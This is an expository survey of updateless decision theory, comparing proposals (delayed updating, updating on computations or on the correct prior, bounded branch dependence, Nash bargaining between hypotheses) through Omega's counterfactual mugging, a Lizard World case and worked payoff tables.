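Wyeth's argument needs some qualification, because evidence can bring even updateless agents into agreement if it is the same in all the branches that matter. Suppose that before the toss both agents watch a thousand tosses of the coin, about half of which land heads, and that both priors gave some probability to the coin's being fair. Each agent has the same record whether the next toss lands heads or tails. When deciding what to do, each therefore weighs heads with this record against tails with this record. The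 two weights are nearly equal under both priors, so both agents will pay. Evidence that distinguishes one linked branch from another, like the sight of tails or the absence of lizards, never changes the weights.

The severity of the remaining problem depends on when we fix the prior. Wyeth spent a week talking with updateless decision theorists and found no agreement about this. On the strongest view, we fix it at a point before the agent existed, in case others studied its code when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then choose its commitments knowing nothing about the universe except what it could work out by pure reason. Wyeth isn't sure that any prior would be safe to use this way unless it reflected near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

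A later starting point, such as the moment when the agent first knows some basic facts, seems more sensible to Wyeth. He says the agent couldn't simply make all its commitments at that point because it couldn't think of them all at once. Dai's version also keeps the agent's early uncertainty about mathematics. Wyeth objects that the agent could then follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation, and says he would not build a robot that way.

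Someone might defend the earliest starting point by saying that all mathematically possible worlds are real and that the updateless agent does best across them as a whole. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe that all these worlds are real. Even if they are, he doubts that a workable agent could have preferences about the whole collection, and he expects that agents who cared only about our universe would outcompete agents with such preferences here.

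### Whether an agent has anything better to trust

Demski presents the main defence of UDT through an imaginary Bayesian, who argues that an updateless agent departs from what is best in its own branch only when the effects in other branches are important enough to justify it. If we make the agent drop those branches, the Bayesian says, we are telling it to ignore good reasons.

This is correct according to the agent's own prior, but Demski replies that a reason supplied by the prior need not be a good one. The author of a thought experiment can guarantee that the prior describes the situation correctly by stipulating that the coin is fair and Omega is honest, but real agents have no such guarantee. An agent that names the wrong urn to please the lizards is acting on an absurd reason, even though that reason is sufficient by its prior.

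The Bayesian then asks what else the agent could use, since its prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. He cites Ben Levinstein's result that an agent who values beliefs for the decisions they lead to will tend to expect its own beliefs to be the most useful it could have. Demski points out that the result applies only to alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, even if she doesn't know what they are. She can trust her own future beliefs for the same reason.

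The Bayesian can also reply that once Alice finds out what Bob believes, she can treat it as evidence, and her policy can respond to it without any change of prior. Demski objects that Bob's beliefs may be too complicated for Alice to have considered every form they might take. But he doesn't want to rely on this objection, because it would leave UDT as the ideal, with updating as a less demanding substitute for agents that lack the computing power for UDT.

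The appeal to accuracy also has a gap, given the earlier distinction between beliefs and standpoint. Trusting someone's beliefs about what happened doesn't commit Alice to weighing policies by those beliefs. Before Omega's toss, she knows that her later credence about the coin will be more accurate than her present one, yet she still wants her later self to pay on tails. To justify changing the weights, she needs a reason to think that the prior was a bad one to choose by, and the coin landing tails isn't enough by itself.

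Demski ends up close to this view. Since the coin landed tails, the most accurate probability for heads would be zero. But he thinks that when we set up the problem, we treat one half as the *correct* probability in some sense beyond accuracy. He tentatively suggests that a toss is fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence in which about half the tosses land heads, with no other pattern that the agent could exploit. This would explain why paying is so much more attractive when a new coin is tossed each week. It is less clear what sequence would determine the correct weight for Lizard World.

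The commenter who raised the apple God was also unsure that priors are just a matter of opinion, but saw no special problem about learning and was content to keep paying Omega. The commenter thought that working out what an agent's prior should be is a task for philosophy, and that a reasonable prior would presumably give such gods a low probability to begin with. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent can settle on a good prior before it relies on one. If it can, the lizards needn't be a problem. If it can recognize a good prior only after learning about the world, it has to start with a worse one.

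### Uncertainty about the prior itself

Meacham leaves open which initial credences his theory should use. They might be the first ones the agent actually had, the ones it ought to have had with no evidence, or those of an ideal subject in its situation. Demski's complaint applies most strongly to the first option, because an agent's actual first credences could be silly. The other two avoid the complaint by requiring a good prior, but an agent may not know which prior that is.

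Meacham offers a second formula that allows for some of this uncertainty. The agent lists the initial credences it might have had, calculates each strategy's expected value under each candidate, and averages the results using its *current* credences about which candidate is right. Suppose it can't remember whether it originally gave heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/200. Paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 if the prior was 1/2 and −$49.50 if it was 1/200, so the agent pays unless it is more than about 99 percent sure that the prior was 1/200. New evidence about its prior can change this decision. But if the agent knows that it gave Lizard World one chance in a million, averaging makes no difference.

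Meacham also considers the worry that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. If "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility now, he thinks the worry assumes the standard theory instead of arguing for it. If the question is why anyone should believe the committal theory, he answers that its intuitively correct verdicts support it. Judging the theory by its verdicts seems fair, and Meacham accepts that rules like his have some counterintuitive consequences. The Lizard World case shows another, which is a large one if priors have to be broad.

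Demski uses an example about AI to argue that people already want some updating about priors. In the example, designers know exactly what humans value and can build a working updateless AI, but still have to choose its prior. The imaginary Bayesian recommends the human prior. Nobody knows precisely what that is, so Demski supposes that there are two candidates, and that an AI that split its weight evenly between them would cause a catastrophe, judged by the correct one. The Bayesian agrees that the AI should find out which candidate is correct and then use only that one, which Demski says concedes his point.

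A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that an updateless AI can act on evidence without updating. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation will reveal which is which. The commenter argued that the AI can do the computation and open the right envelope because its policy already depends on the result.

Demski answered with an AI that is equally unsure whether puppies or rainbows are what it values. Rainbows are easier to make, so it can produce 100 units of value in rainbows if they matter, or 90 in puppies if those do. It will find out which before it acts. The results depend on whether each candidate set of values applies only to the world where it is the correct one, or to both worlds:

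| Policy | Values apply only in their own world | Values apply in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever turns out not to matter | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the AI learns what it values and acts on it, as the commenter expected. In the second, it makes rainbows after learning that it values puppies. The prior still gives half its weight to the possibility that rainbows matter, and if they had, they would have mattered in the puppy world too. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". In a follow-up, *Geometric UDT*, he worries that maximizing a prior expectation over possible values would basically prevent an AI from learning the right ones.

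When the commenter doubted that nosy values made sense, Demski said that this would help his argument, since a broad prior contains plenty of nonsense. He also thought they made some sense, since a person can want paperclips to exist even in a world where their counterpart doesn't care about them.

### Whether an agent would keep its prior

Another argument for keeping the prior is that an updateful agent that foresees an offer like Omega's will want to rewrite itself as one that pays. The Bayesian concludes that any move away from updatelessness is unstable.

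In 2024, Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT is stable either. He thought that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself because of its ignorance, and that if he could see UDT's problem with learning, so could a rational agent. One commenter suspected that an updateless agent would want to change itself even if it weren't ignorant, because its choice now and its choice next year might be linked to different things in the world. It could then prefer that its later self not act on links that its present choice doesn't have. Demski agreed that ruling this out requires a big assumption, but he expected UDT to need an assumption of that kind.

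His remark about the missing theorem is out of date, because Demski and colleagues sketched basic stability results for several versions of UDT in 2025. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, they proved that an agent using the original UDT has no strict preference for modifying itself if it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This supports the Bayesian's side for ideal agents. But the agent that worried Demski starts with a broad prior and a poor grasp of its consequences, so the theorem doesn't show that this agent would be right not to modify itself. Demski has not abandoned UDT. In *Coherent Care*, he says he isn't trying to show that it is the perfect decision theory, but he still wants to persuade friends who don't see its appeal.

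## Proposals for which information to update on

An agent that never updates may go on weighing the lizards forever, while one that always updates turns down Omega's bargain. Many agents update on some of what they learn but not the rest. In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues only against "naively updateful" theories and deliberately leaves room for such agents. Here, updating on a fact means scoring policies by probabilities conditioned on it, not just learning it.

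### Learning everything and choosing what to use

The obvious proposal is that the agent should learn all it can and then decide which information to use, since an agent can know a fact without acting on it.

Soto objects that the decision about which information to use either depends on that information or doesn't. If it does, an agent that has seen tails finds that using this fact saves $100 and refuses to pay Omega, so it has already lost the benefit of not updating. If the decision doesn't depend on the information, Soto says, the agent is simply being updateless. Adding another level, at which the agent decides how to decide what to use, raises the same problem.

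We can test this with a quiz-show host, whom Soto mentions in a footnote. Suppose an agent can calculate the trillionth digit of pi, and considers even and odd equally likely until it does. With probability one half, the host will offer it $1,000 for saying correctly whether the digit is even. Otherwise Omega will play its usual game, treating an odd digit as tails and an even digit as heads.

| What the agent does | Quiz | Omega's game | Average |
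|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the digit uncalculated, guesses in the quiz, pays Omega | $500 | $4,950 | $2,725 |
| Calculates the digit and uses it in both | $1,000 | 0 | $500 |
| Calculates the digit and uses it only in the quiz | $1,000 | $4,950 | $2,975 |

The agent can choose the bottom row using its prior, before it knows the digit. This makes it updateless, as Soto says, but it still gets the full value of the digit in the quiz. His objection sounds more serious than this partly because he uses the word "update" differently. In his formal treatment, an agent updates on a piece of information if it would have acted differently had the information been different. By that definition, the walker who heeds the forecast has updated, and a completely updateless agent does the same thing whatever happens, as one puzzled reader pointed out.

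The regress ends once the agent uses some prior to select which information to update on, so the selection can be no better than that prior. The bottom row was available only because the agent had listed both situations in advance. Soto accepts that an agent with such a list could commit to using the digit in the quiz and nowhere else, but he thinks we usually don't know which situations we will face, how a fact would help in them, or even which facts we might learn.

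*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turns this idea into a procedure using the *logical inductor* from *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares these probabilities to share prices, which the inductor sets each day as a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The agent runs an inductor for a short time and picks the policy that looks best according to its prices. That policy then determines how the agent uses whatever a longer run discovers.

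Here the short run serves as the prior, and someone has to choose its length. A very short run gives nearly arbitrary prices, but if the run is long enough to calculate Omega's digit, the agent will refuse to pay. The essay reports that the method solves several problems that seem to require updatelessness about mathematics, but expresses doubt that it will provide the insight we would want from a real solution.

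### Updating on computations but not on observations

One of Soto's readers suggested a simpler rule, which is to update on what the agent works out by thinking but not on what it observes. An agent that follows this rule pays Omega when a coin lands tails. The rule also avoids one of Wyeth's worries, that an updateless robot could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation.

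The reader's main reason was that the rule never discourages clear thinking. Soto had described a *commitment race*, in which each driver in a game of chicken worries that it will decide to give way if it thinks harder about the other driver. Each therefore commits to going straight while it still knows very little, and they crash. The reader thought such races would end reasonably if agents always acted on their latest reasoning.

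The rule fails when Omega uses a digit of pi, a case that *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls *counterlogical mugging*. Once the agent has worked out that the digit is odd, it gives no weight to the possibility that it is even and keeps its $100. This also undermines the claim about clear thinking. An agent that follows the rule can't take the option in the bottom row of the table, because once it has calculated the digit, it will use it in Omega's game. Skipping the calculation is its best remaining option, worth $2,725 instead of $500.

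Although the digit could not have been different, an agent that refuses to pay can still miss out on real money. Suppose Omega uses a new digit each week, chosen from so far along that the agent can't calculate it in advance. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) studies agents that face a long series of such problems without knowing every logical consequence of what they believe. They keep testing each hypothesis they can efficiently compute, and follow the ones that deliver the rewards they predict. These agents learn to value a pseudo-random lottery at its average payoff, just as they would a random one. An agent that can't see a pattern in the digits can treat each new digit like a coin flip, and if it is willing to pay Omega, it will collect $10,000 in about half the weeks.

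The reader who proposed the rule accepted this loss because he doubted that such muggings would be common. An agent that expected one could commit to paying before calculating, for instance by building another agent that would pay. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much, so it might choose badly.

He also doubts there is a sharp line between computations and observations, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who denied that we can cleanly separate truths that depend on meaning alone from truths that depend on experience. The reader answered that an agent can draw the line for itself by counting whatever arrives through its senses as an observation and whatever it works out internally as a computation.

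That line is clear enough to use, but it gives strange results. An agent that reads the digit off Nesov's calculator has made an observation, so it pays Omega. If it does the same calculation in its head, it refuses, even though it learns the same fact. Demski and colleagues also point out that mathematical inferences are easier or harder to make rather than simply known or unknown, so the agent's confidence may rise gradually. If partial reasoning makes the agent 99 percent sure that the digit is odd, paying still has an expected value of $1 (0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100). At 99.5 percent, the expected value is about −$50.

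Soto also worries that other agents could exploit how an agent responds to its own reasoning. Updating on computations would be safe if the agent could be sure this wouldn't happen. But some agents may start from different priors and commit early, expecting others to think the matter through and give way. The reader didn't see why a few such agents would be a problem.

Regardless of these doubts, the rule doesn't answer the complaint about fixed priors. The agent learns by observation that the reused coin landed tails, so it pays forever. It also learns by observation that it lives on Earth, so it keeps giving weight to the lizards.

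### Staying updateless about mathematics

An agent might instead treat mathematical facts the same way an updateless agent treats coin flips. But its mathematical "prior" would be terrible. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, because the inductor hasn't had time to make them coherent. A policy chosen using those prices would be basically arbitrary.

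They want bad early beliefs to do little harm once the agent has better information, and illustrate this with a variant of Omega's game. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. The agent will have to pay $10 if the coin lands on the losing side and stands to get $100 if it lands on the winning side, so paying is worthwhile unless the probability of the losing side is above 10/11. If ten practice tosses all land on the losing side, the probability of that side rises to 11/12.

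The agent should use the evidence from the practice tosses exactly when Omega's reasoning takes that evidence as given. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after these particular tosses, the agent should act on them and refuse to pay. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay, just as it would with a fair coin.

To apply this to a digit of pi, we need to say what else would have been true if the digit had been even. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes that we can answer such questions using a trustworthy set of axioms, from which we could derive what the agent would have achieved with another strategy. It proposes a substitute for updatelessness based on those answers, but doesn't provide the axioms.

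Demski and colleagues instead treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation, so a policy assigns an act to every possible state of belief. However, a sentence that lists all the prices an inductor has set is much longer than any sentence it has priced, so the inductor gives no probability to the observations that the policy is supposed to cover. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat dealt with this problem by imposing extra conditions on how the agent treats sentences too long to have prices.

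The agent also has to judge what would follow from its acts, and Soto suggested a condition that might help. If the agent believes something is true of every number, it should believe it of each particular number, even when the sentence saying so is very long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions like these would make UDT1 work under mathematical uncertainty, but as of 2025 they had no proof. Demski had already tried to combine UDT with logical induction in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 technical report with Soto and Alex Appel. Demski and colleagues now say the version of UDT it achieved was not very good. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether anyone can achieve more than the partial version that policy selection provides.

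### Updating after a delay

Demski's own proposals concern when an agent updates. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the probabilities it would have if it conditionalized on everything it had observed by week *n*. An agent satisfies *Eventual Learning* if in week *t* it chooses the policy that looks best according to P_f(*t*), where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without bound. The agent can delay updating on an observation, but it eventually updates on every one.

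The simplest version is a fixed delay of *k* weeks, so that *f*(*t*) = *t* − *k*, or zero in the first *k* weeks. Suppose the agent sees Omega's coin land tails in week 1, and Omega asks for $100 every week because of that toss. In weeks 1 to *k*, the agent has not yet updated on the result, so it still assigns heads a probability of one half and pays. In week *k* + 1, it updates on the result and stops paying, having paid $100 × *k* in total.

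If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the result is always less than *k* weeks old when Omega asks, provided *k* is at least 1. The agent therefore pays every time. The table shows what different delays are worth by the original prior over 100 weeks:

| Delay | Most the agent can lose on one reused coin | Prior expected total, one reused coin | Prior expected total, new coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
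| 1 week | $100 | $4,950 | $495,000 |
| 10 weeks | $1,000 | $49,500 | $495,000 |
| 52 weeks | $5,200 | $257,400 | $495,000 |
| Never updates | $10,000 | $495,000 | $495,000 |

Eventual Learning also allows delays that grow. If *f*(*t*) is half of *t*, rounded down, a coin that the agent first sees in week 20 keeps its weight until week 40, so the agent pays 20 times. Each coin costs the agent a limited amount, but no single limit applies to all coins. An agent with no delay also satisfies the definition, although it always refuses Omega. Demski had in mind a slower learner that comes to pay on new coins, and he didn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

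One weakness of a fixed delay is that if Omega tosses the coin, shows the agent the result and waits *k* weeks before asking, the agent refuses even the first request. Some people may welcome this. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* considers someone who learns that the coin landed tails and only later hears about the bargain, and whose intuition is to keep the money in some circumstances but not in others. But how long ago the agent learned the result seems a poor way to distinguish those circumstances, since Omega's offer is equally good by the prior in the first week and the eleventh.

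The agent also disagrees with its later self. With a ten-week delay, the agent in week 1 places a value of $445,500 on the 90 payments it will later refuse, so it has a strong reason to bind itself to keep paying. Demski's imaginary Bayesian would therefore call the rule unstable.

*Learning-UDT* is a stricter condition, which requires that for every *n* there is some week after which all the agent's choices are best by P_n. An agent can meet it with new coins, because whatever the agent has seen by week *n*, it still assigns probability one half to heads on every later toss. Paying is therefore best by P_n in every week after *n*.

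If the same coin is reused every week, P₀ recommends paying every week forever, while P₁, which has been updated on seeing tails, recommends never paying. No behaviour can satisfy both, so an agent whose prior includes an endlessly reused coin cannot satisfy Learning-UDT once it has met one. The condition therefore restricts which priors an updateless agent may have, whereas an agent with any prior can adopt a delay. Demski left open whether a prior can be rich enough for an agent to learn from and still meet the condition.

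For a digit of pi, one commenter suggested a less arbitrary delay, in which the agent pays until the day it would have worked out the digit had Omega never appeared. But this requires the agent to know how its research would have gone without Omega.

### Updating on which prior is correct

Under a third proposal, the agent updates on which prior is correct, but not on chance events that the prior describes. Demski's example is the AI with two candidates for the human prior. Once the AI learns which is correct, it acts as an ordinary updateless agent with that prior. If that prior gives Omega's coin an even chance, the AI pays when the coin lands tails.

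Meacham's second formula, which averages over the priors an agent might have started with, has the same structure as Demski's proposal. But Meacham's agent is unsure which prior it *had*, while Demski's is unsure which one it *should* use, so it can remember giving Lizard World a probability of one in a million and still decide that this was a mistake.

The rule depends heavily on how the agent divides up its uncertainty. A probability of one half for heads might be a single prior that treats the coin as fair. It might also be an average of several candidates that the agent considers equally likely to be correct. In the table, the agent sees tails, revises its confidence in the candidates by Bayes' rule, and leaves each candidate's own probabilities alone:

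| How the agent arrives at one half | Weight on heads after seeing tails | Value of paying Omega |
|---|---|---|
| One prior, which gives heads 1/2 | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| Two candidates, which give heads 1/4 and 3/4 | 3/8 | $3,687.50 |
| Two candidates, one certain of heads and one certain of tails | 0 | −$100 |

All three agents would have bet on the toss at the same odds, but the last one never pays Omega. For that agent, learning which prior is correct is the same as learning how the coin landed. Without some standard for what makes a prior correct, the rule could allow anything from full updating to none.

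Accuracy can't be the standard, because it would favour the candidate that was certain of tails. Demski's suggestion about sequences with no exploitable pattern rules out the last row. It also gives a remote digit of pi a probability of one half for an agent that can't calculate the digit. A faster agent would see patterns that a slower one misses, so on this standard the correct prior depends on the agent's computing power.

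The suggestion doesn't help with Lizard World. Suppose the agent is choosing between a prior that gives Lizard World one chance in a million and another that gives it one in a trillion, and the lizards offer $100 billion. The offer is worth $100,000 in expectation under the first prior and ten cents under the second. The agent will pay Omega once it is a little over 95 percent sure that the second prior is correct. But living on Earth is almost no evidence for this, because both priors made Earth nearly certain. Since more observations of its own world wouldn't help, the agent would need an argument about which worlds deserve weight.

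*Open-minded updatelessness*, as first formulated, allows for such arguments by letting an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of possibilities it had not considered, or when it reflects on the principles for choosing priors. Soto asks why this should be any safer than other kinds of updating. What an agent comes to endorse is another fact about the world, and a predictor could penalize the agent for revising its prior just as it could for responding to a coin flip.

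Demski was willing to assume that nobody does this, as long as the resulting theory still behaved sensibly if the assumption proved false. A defender of open-minded updatelessness argued that if the agent knows of a specific reason to expect punishment, the approach can itself recommend that the agent stop revising its prior. If the agent knows of none, the defender argued, it has no particular reason to expect revision to do more harm than good. This seems reasonable, but it relies on the agent's present beliefs, whose quality is in doubt, to decide which revisions are safe.

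### The rules on four cases

To compare the rules, suppose Omega asks for $100 in each of 100 weeks, and consider four cases. In the first, Omega flips a new coin each week. In the second, it uses a single coin flip for all 100 weeks, which lands tails in week 1. In the third, it uses a single digit of pi, which the agent works out in week 1 before Omega asks. In the fourth, Omega again flips a new coin each week, but the prior also assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the existence of lizards who offer $1 trillion to an agent that would refuse every request. Under the prior, the expected value of the lizards' offer is $1 million, compared with $495,000 from Omega.

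| The agent updates on | New coins | One reused coin | A digit of pi | Lizard World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pays every week | Pays every week | Pays every week | Refuses, to please the lizards |
| Everything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, ignoring the lizards |
| Its own computations | Pays every week | Pays every week | Refuses | Refuses, to please the lizards |
| Everything, after ten weeks | Pays every week | Pays ten times | Pays ten times | Pays from week 11 at the latest |
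| Which prior is correct | Pays every week | Pays every week, if one half is correct | Pays every week, if one half is correct | Pays only if it decides that the lizards' weight was a mistake |

We can also work out how far each rule falls short of the best policy by the original prior:

| The agent updates on | New coins | One reused coin | A digit of pi | Lizard World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
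| Everything | $495,000 | $495,000 | $495,000 | 0 |
| Its own computations | 0 | 0 | $495,000 | 0 |
| Everything, after ten weeks | 0 | $445,500 | $445,500 | At least $505,000 |
| Which prior is correct | 0 | 0, if one half is correct | 0, if one half is correct | 0 or $505,000 |

The agent that updates on everything loses nothing in Lizard World because the lizards reward what it would have done anyway. The top row is zero by definition, so we can't use these costs to decide whether the agent should depart from its prior. If we score the Lizard World column using a prior that leaves out the lizards, the agent that never updates loses $495,000 and the one with the ten-week delay loses at most $49,500.

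Soto calls the choice of what to update on a *free parameter*. He and Demski had hoped that their framework based on logical inductors would reconcile learning with the benefits of updatelessness, but he concluded that it only made the trade-off clearer. If the agent judges by its prior, it will always choose to update on nothing. If it judges by its posterior, once it has one, it will choose to use everything. Justifying a rule in between requires further beliefs about which situations the agent will meet and who will be predicting it.

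Even the range of options is hard to survey. With three facts to learn, an agent might decline to update on any of eight sets of facts. These sets don't form a single scale from less to more updateless, because declining to update only on one fact is neither more nor less updateless than declining to update only on another. When the list of facts is infinite, the agent has to adopt a program that sorts them into those it will update on and those it won't, without having seen how the program will sort them all. Studying the program more closely may reveal the facts that the agent wanted to leave out of its decision.

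Soto thinks the practical answer depends on the details of our own situation, such as whether some kinds of discovery are usually safe to act on. He expects little from further work on a general formula. Demski still sees value in theory whose assumptions gradually become more realistic, and he points out that in repeated cases an agent can pay Omega some of the time, gaining part of the benefit without losing too much in any one branch. Soto replies that at each request the agent must still choose between using the information and ignoring it. Both are right, but it is still worth limiting total losses, and an agent could do this by capping the weight it gives to unrealized worlds instead of choosing which facts to update on.

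## Proposals to limit the weight of unrealized worlds

An agent that never updates and chooses one policy using one prior can still limit what it gives up for the sake of other branches. Demski has suggested restricting the prior to limit how much branches can depend on each other. He has also explored replacing the sum in UDT's formula with a bargain, so that the agent can't sacrifice one possibility entirely for another.

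### A limit on how far branches depend on each other

An agent with a restricted prior still maximizes prior expected utility. Suppose its prior assigns zero probability to Omega rewarding more than ten payments based on the same toss. If Omega reuses a toss that landed tails, the agent pays ten times and stops, because under its prior an eleventh payment would have earned nothing had the coin landed heads. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent pays every week.

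An agent that updates after ten weeks does the same in both cases, but the agent with the restricted prior has no conflict with its later self. The agent with the restricted prior also pays if Omega waits a year before the first request, because the limit applies to the number of payments, not to how long ago the coin was tossed.

Limiting how many decisions an unrealized world can influence does not limit how important those decisions are. Suppose the lizards in a one-in-a-million Lizard World offer $1 trillion, but their reward can depend only on the agent's first ten answers to Omega. If Omega makes 100 requests, each on a new coin, the agent refuses ten and accepts 90, for an expected $445,500 instead of the $495,000 expected from accepting them all. But the lizards could still determine a single, very important decision, so the limit would also have to cover the size of the reward.

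Demski compares the restriction to an assumption in learning theory about *traps*, which are mistakes that nothing the agent does later can make up for. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) gives an example with two possible environments. In one, an agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes act *a*, but if it ever takes act *b*, it earns 0 forever. In the other, the two acts swap roles. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected total falls short of what the best policy for its environment would have earned. If an agent learns successfully, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. No agent can guarantee that here, because it can't know which environment it is in before it acts, and after one wrong act it loses 1 in every later round.

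Theorists therefore need a further assumption to prove that agents can learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that an agent can recover most of the value by switching to the best policy at any time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) say in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that agents can recover from any error.

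Assuming bounded dependence between branches could help UDT agents learn, much as assuming there are no deadly traps helps other agents learn. As Demski says in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, we don't believe the universe is free of deadly traps, but exploring it to learn isn't rational if it might contain some. Similarly, if one branch can depend on another forever, an updateless agent may never learn to act on what it knows about its own branch. A commenter on the essay saw the same tension in both cases and said that an agent that is careful about traps has to rely on its prior, so it will miss some opportunities it could have discovered only by taking risks.

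Demski's imaginary Bayesian objects that the restriction tells agents to be delusional, unless someone can explain why reality limits such dependence. Demski concedes, for now, that reality does not rule out an endlessly reused coin or Lizard World. Learning theory faces a similar objection. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows, roughly, that where destruction is repeatedly possible, an agent that explores enough to end up acting optimally will be destroyed or incapacitated. According to the paper, this result explains why theorists assume that traps don't exist, but it also gives reason to doubt that we can learn much about the real world from theorems based on that assumption.

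The objection is stronger against an agent with the limit in its prior than against a theorem that assumes the limit. Someone can prove that UDT learns *if* dependence is bounded without believing that it is, but the agent does believe it. When Omega explains that it would have rewarded every payment forever, the agent has to conclude that a perfectly honest predictor is lying or mistaken.

Demski tentatively replies that dependence between branches is always a judgement from the agent's own viewpoint. The agent pays because it believes that Omega's simulation matches what it would really have done, and an agent with limited computing power can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time. The limit might then follow from the agent's limitations, without any claim about the universe. However, a single belief, such as "Omega predicts me correctly every week", can cover endless cases and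 keep the agent paying forever.

Another way to deal with traps is to let the agent ask for help. Kosoy's agent can hand a decision to an adviser who never enters a trap and always has some chance of taking the best act. It then learns to do nearly as well as possible while asking in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove a similar result for environments with infinitely many states, where the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. But an adviser on Earth would be little help with Lizard World. She could show the agent which acts work well on Earth, but it may already know that. It needs advice about how much weight Lizard World deserves, and following that advice would mean changing its prior.

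### Bargaining between hypotheses

Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor suggested to Demski that an agent might treat different possibilities as parties to a negotiation. *Nash bargaining* selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree. Unlike a sum, this product is zero if any party gains nothing.

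In a note to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski applies this to an Omega that comes five times on the strength of one toss. The agent starts with $500, and the baseline is $0 in each branch:

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 10,900 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 20,800 | 6,150,000 |
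| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 30,700 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 40,600 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 50,500 | 0 |

The sum favours paying all five times, while the product favours paying twice.

For an illustration without a fixed end, suppose the agent has an income of $100 a week in each branch and pays Omega in a fraction *q* of weeks. Its average weekly total is 100 + 10,000*q* on heads and 100 − 100*q* on tails. The sum of these is largest when *q* is 1. With a baseline of zero, the bargain instead maximizes

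(100 + 10,000*q*) × (100 − 100*q*)

which is largest when *q* is 0.495. The agent then has $5,050 a week on heads and $50.50 on tails. It doesn't stop paying as time goes on, as Eventual Learning would require. It goes on paying in just under half of all weeks forever.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline in each branch, per week | Fraction of weeks in which the agent pays |
|---|---|
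| $0 | 0.495 |
| $50 | 0.248 |
| $90 | 0.050 |
| $100 | 0 |

It also depends on income. With a baseline of zero and $300 a week, the agent would pay every time.

The last row of the table is the most natural baseline, because each branch has $100 if the agent refuses to pay. Relative to that baseline, any payment makes the tails branch worse off, and the heads branch cannot compensate it. Demski acknowledges this difficulty and asks readers to imagine that sometimes paying Omega is part of a larger agreement. The symmetrical version of the game, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, contains such an agreement. Always paying gains $9,900 in both branches, so it is the bargaining outcome even when the baseline is refusal. In the ordinary game, agreement to pay would require some other deal that benefits the tails branch.

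### A fair prior and an honest one

Demski made the idea more definite in *Geometric UDT* by using what an updateful agent would do as the baseline. His main example is the AI that thinks it is equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, where each set of values applies to both worlds. An updateful AI makes whichever it learns that it values, which is worth 90 if it values puppies and 100 if it values rainbows. Always making rainbows is worth 200 if it values rainbows and nothing if it values puppies. This policy has the higher average value, but it leaves the puppy hypothesis below its baseline, so the bargain excludes it.

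Any policy that does better than this baseline under one hypothesis does worse under the other, so the AI can stick to the baseline and act on the values it discovers. Always making the thing that turns out not to matter would score the same, so the AI also needs a rule to keep the baseline in a tie. Demski considers restricting the prior instead, by giving zero probability to values that apply across worlds, but he is reluctant because human values may be of that kind.

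When no alternative helps one hypothesis without harming another, the policy also maximizes expected utility under some set of weights. Demski calls these weights the *fair* prior, and the probabilities that the agent actually assigns the *honest* prior. In the puppy example, the fair prior gives puppies a weight of 10/19, or about 0.53. In the weekly illustration with a baseline of zero, it gives heads a weight of 1/101, although the coin is fair. At that weight, the expected gain from paying equals the expected cost, so every value of *q* has the same expected utility, and 0.495 is chosen only because it maximizes the product. Under the honest prior, this policy's expected return is about $2,500 a week less than that of always paying.

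A commenter on the essay asked why anyone should accept such a loss. The commenter argued that if both hypotheses give every world equal weight, there is no point in finding out which one is true, and the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski accepts this reasoning if an even split between puppies and rainbows is the best description of what we want. But if the split describes our uncertainty about values we already have, always making rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. He wants a guarantee that holds whichever values are true, even if it lowers the average.

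This seems a good reason to protect each hypothesis about values, but the agent still has to decide which possibilities count as separate hypotheses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, the agent adds up the results for heads and tails in the usual way and pays Omega every week. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, each with the same guarantee, and the baseline is refusal, the agent never pays.

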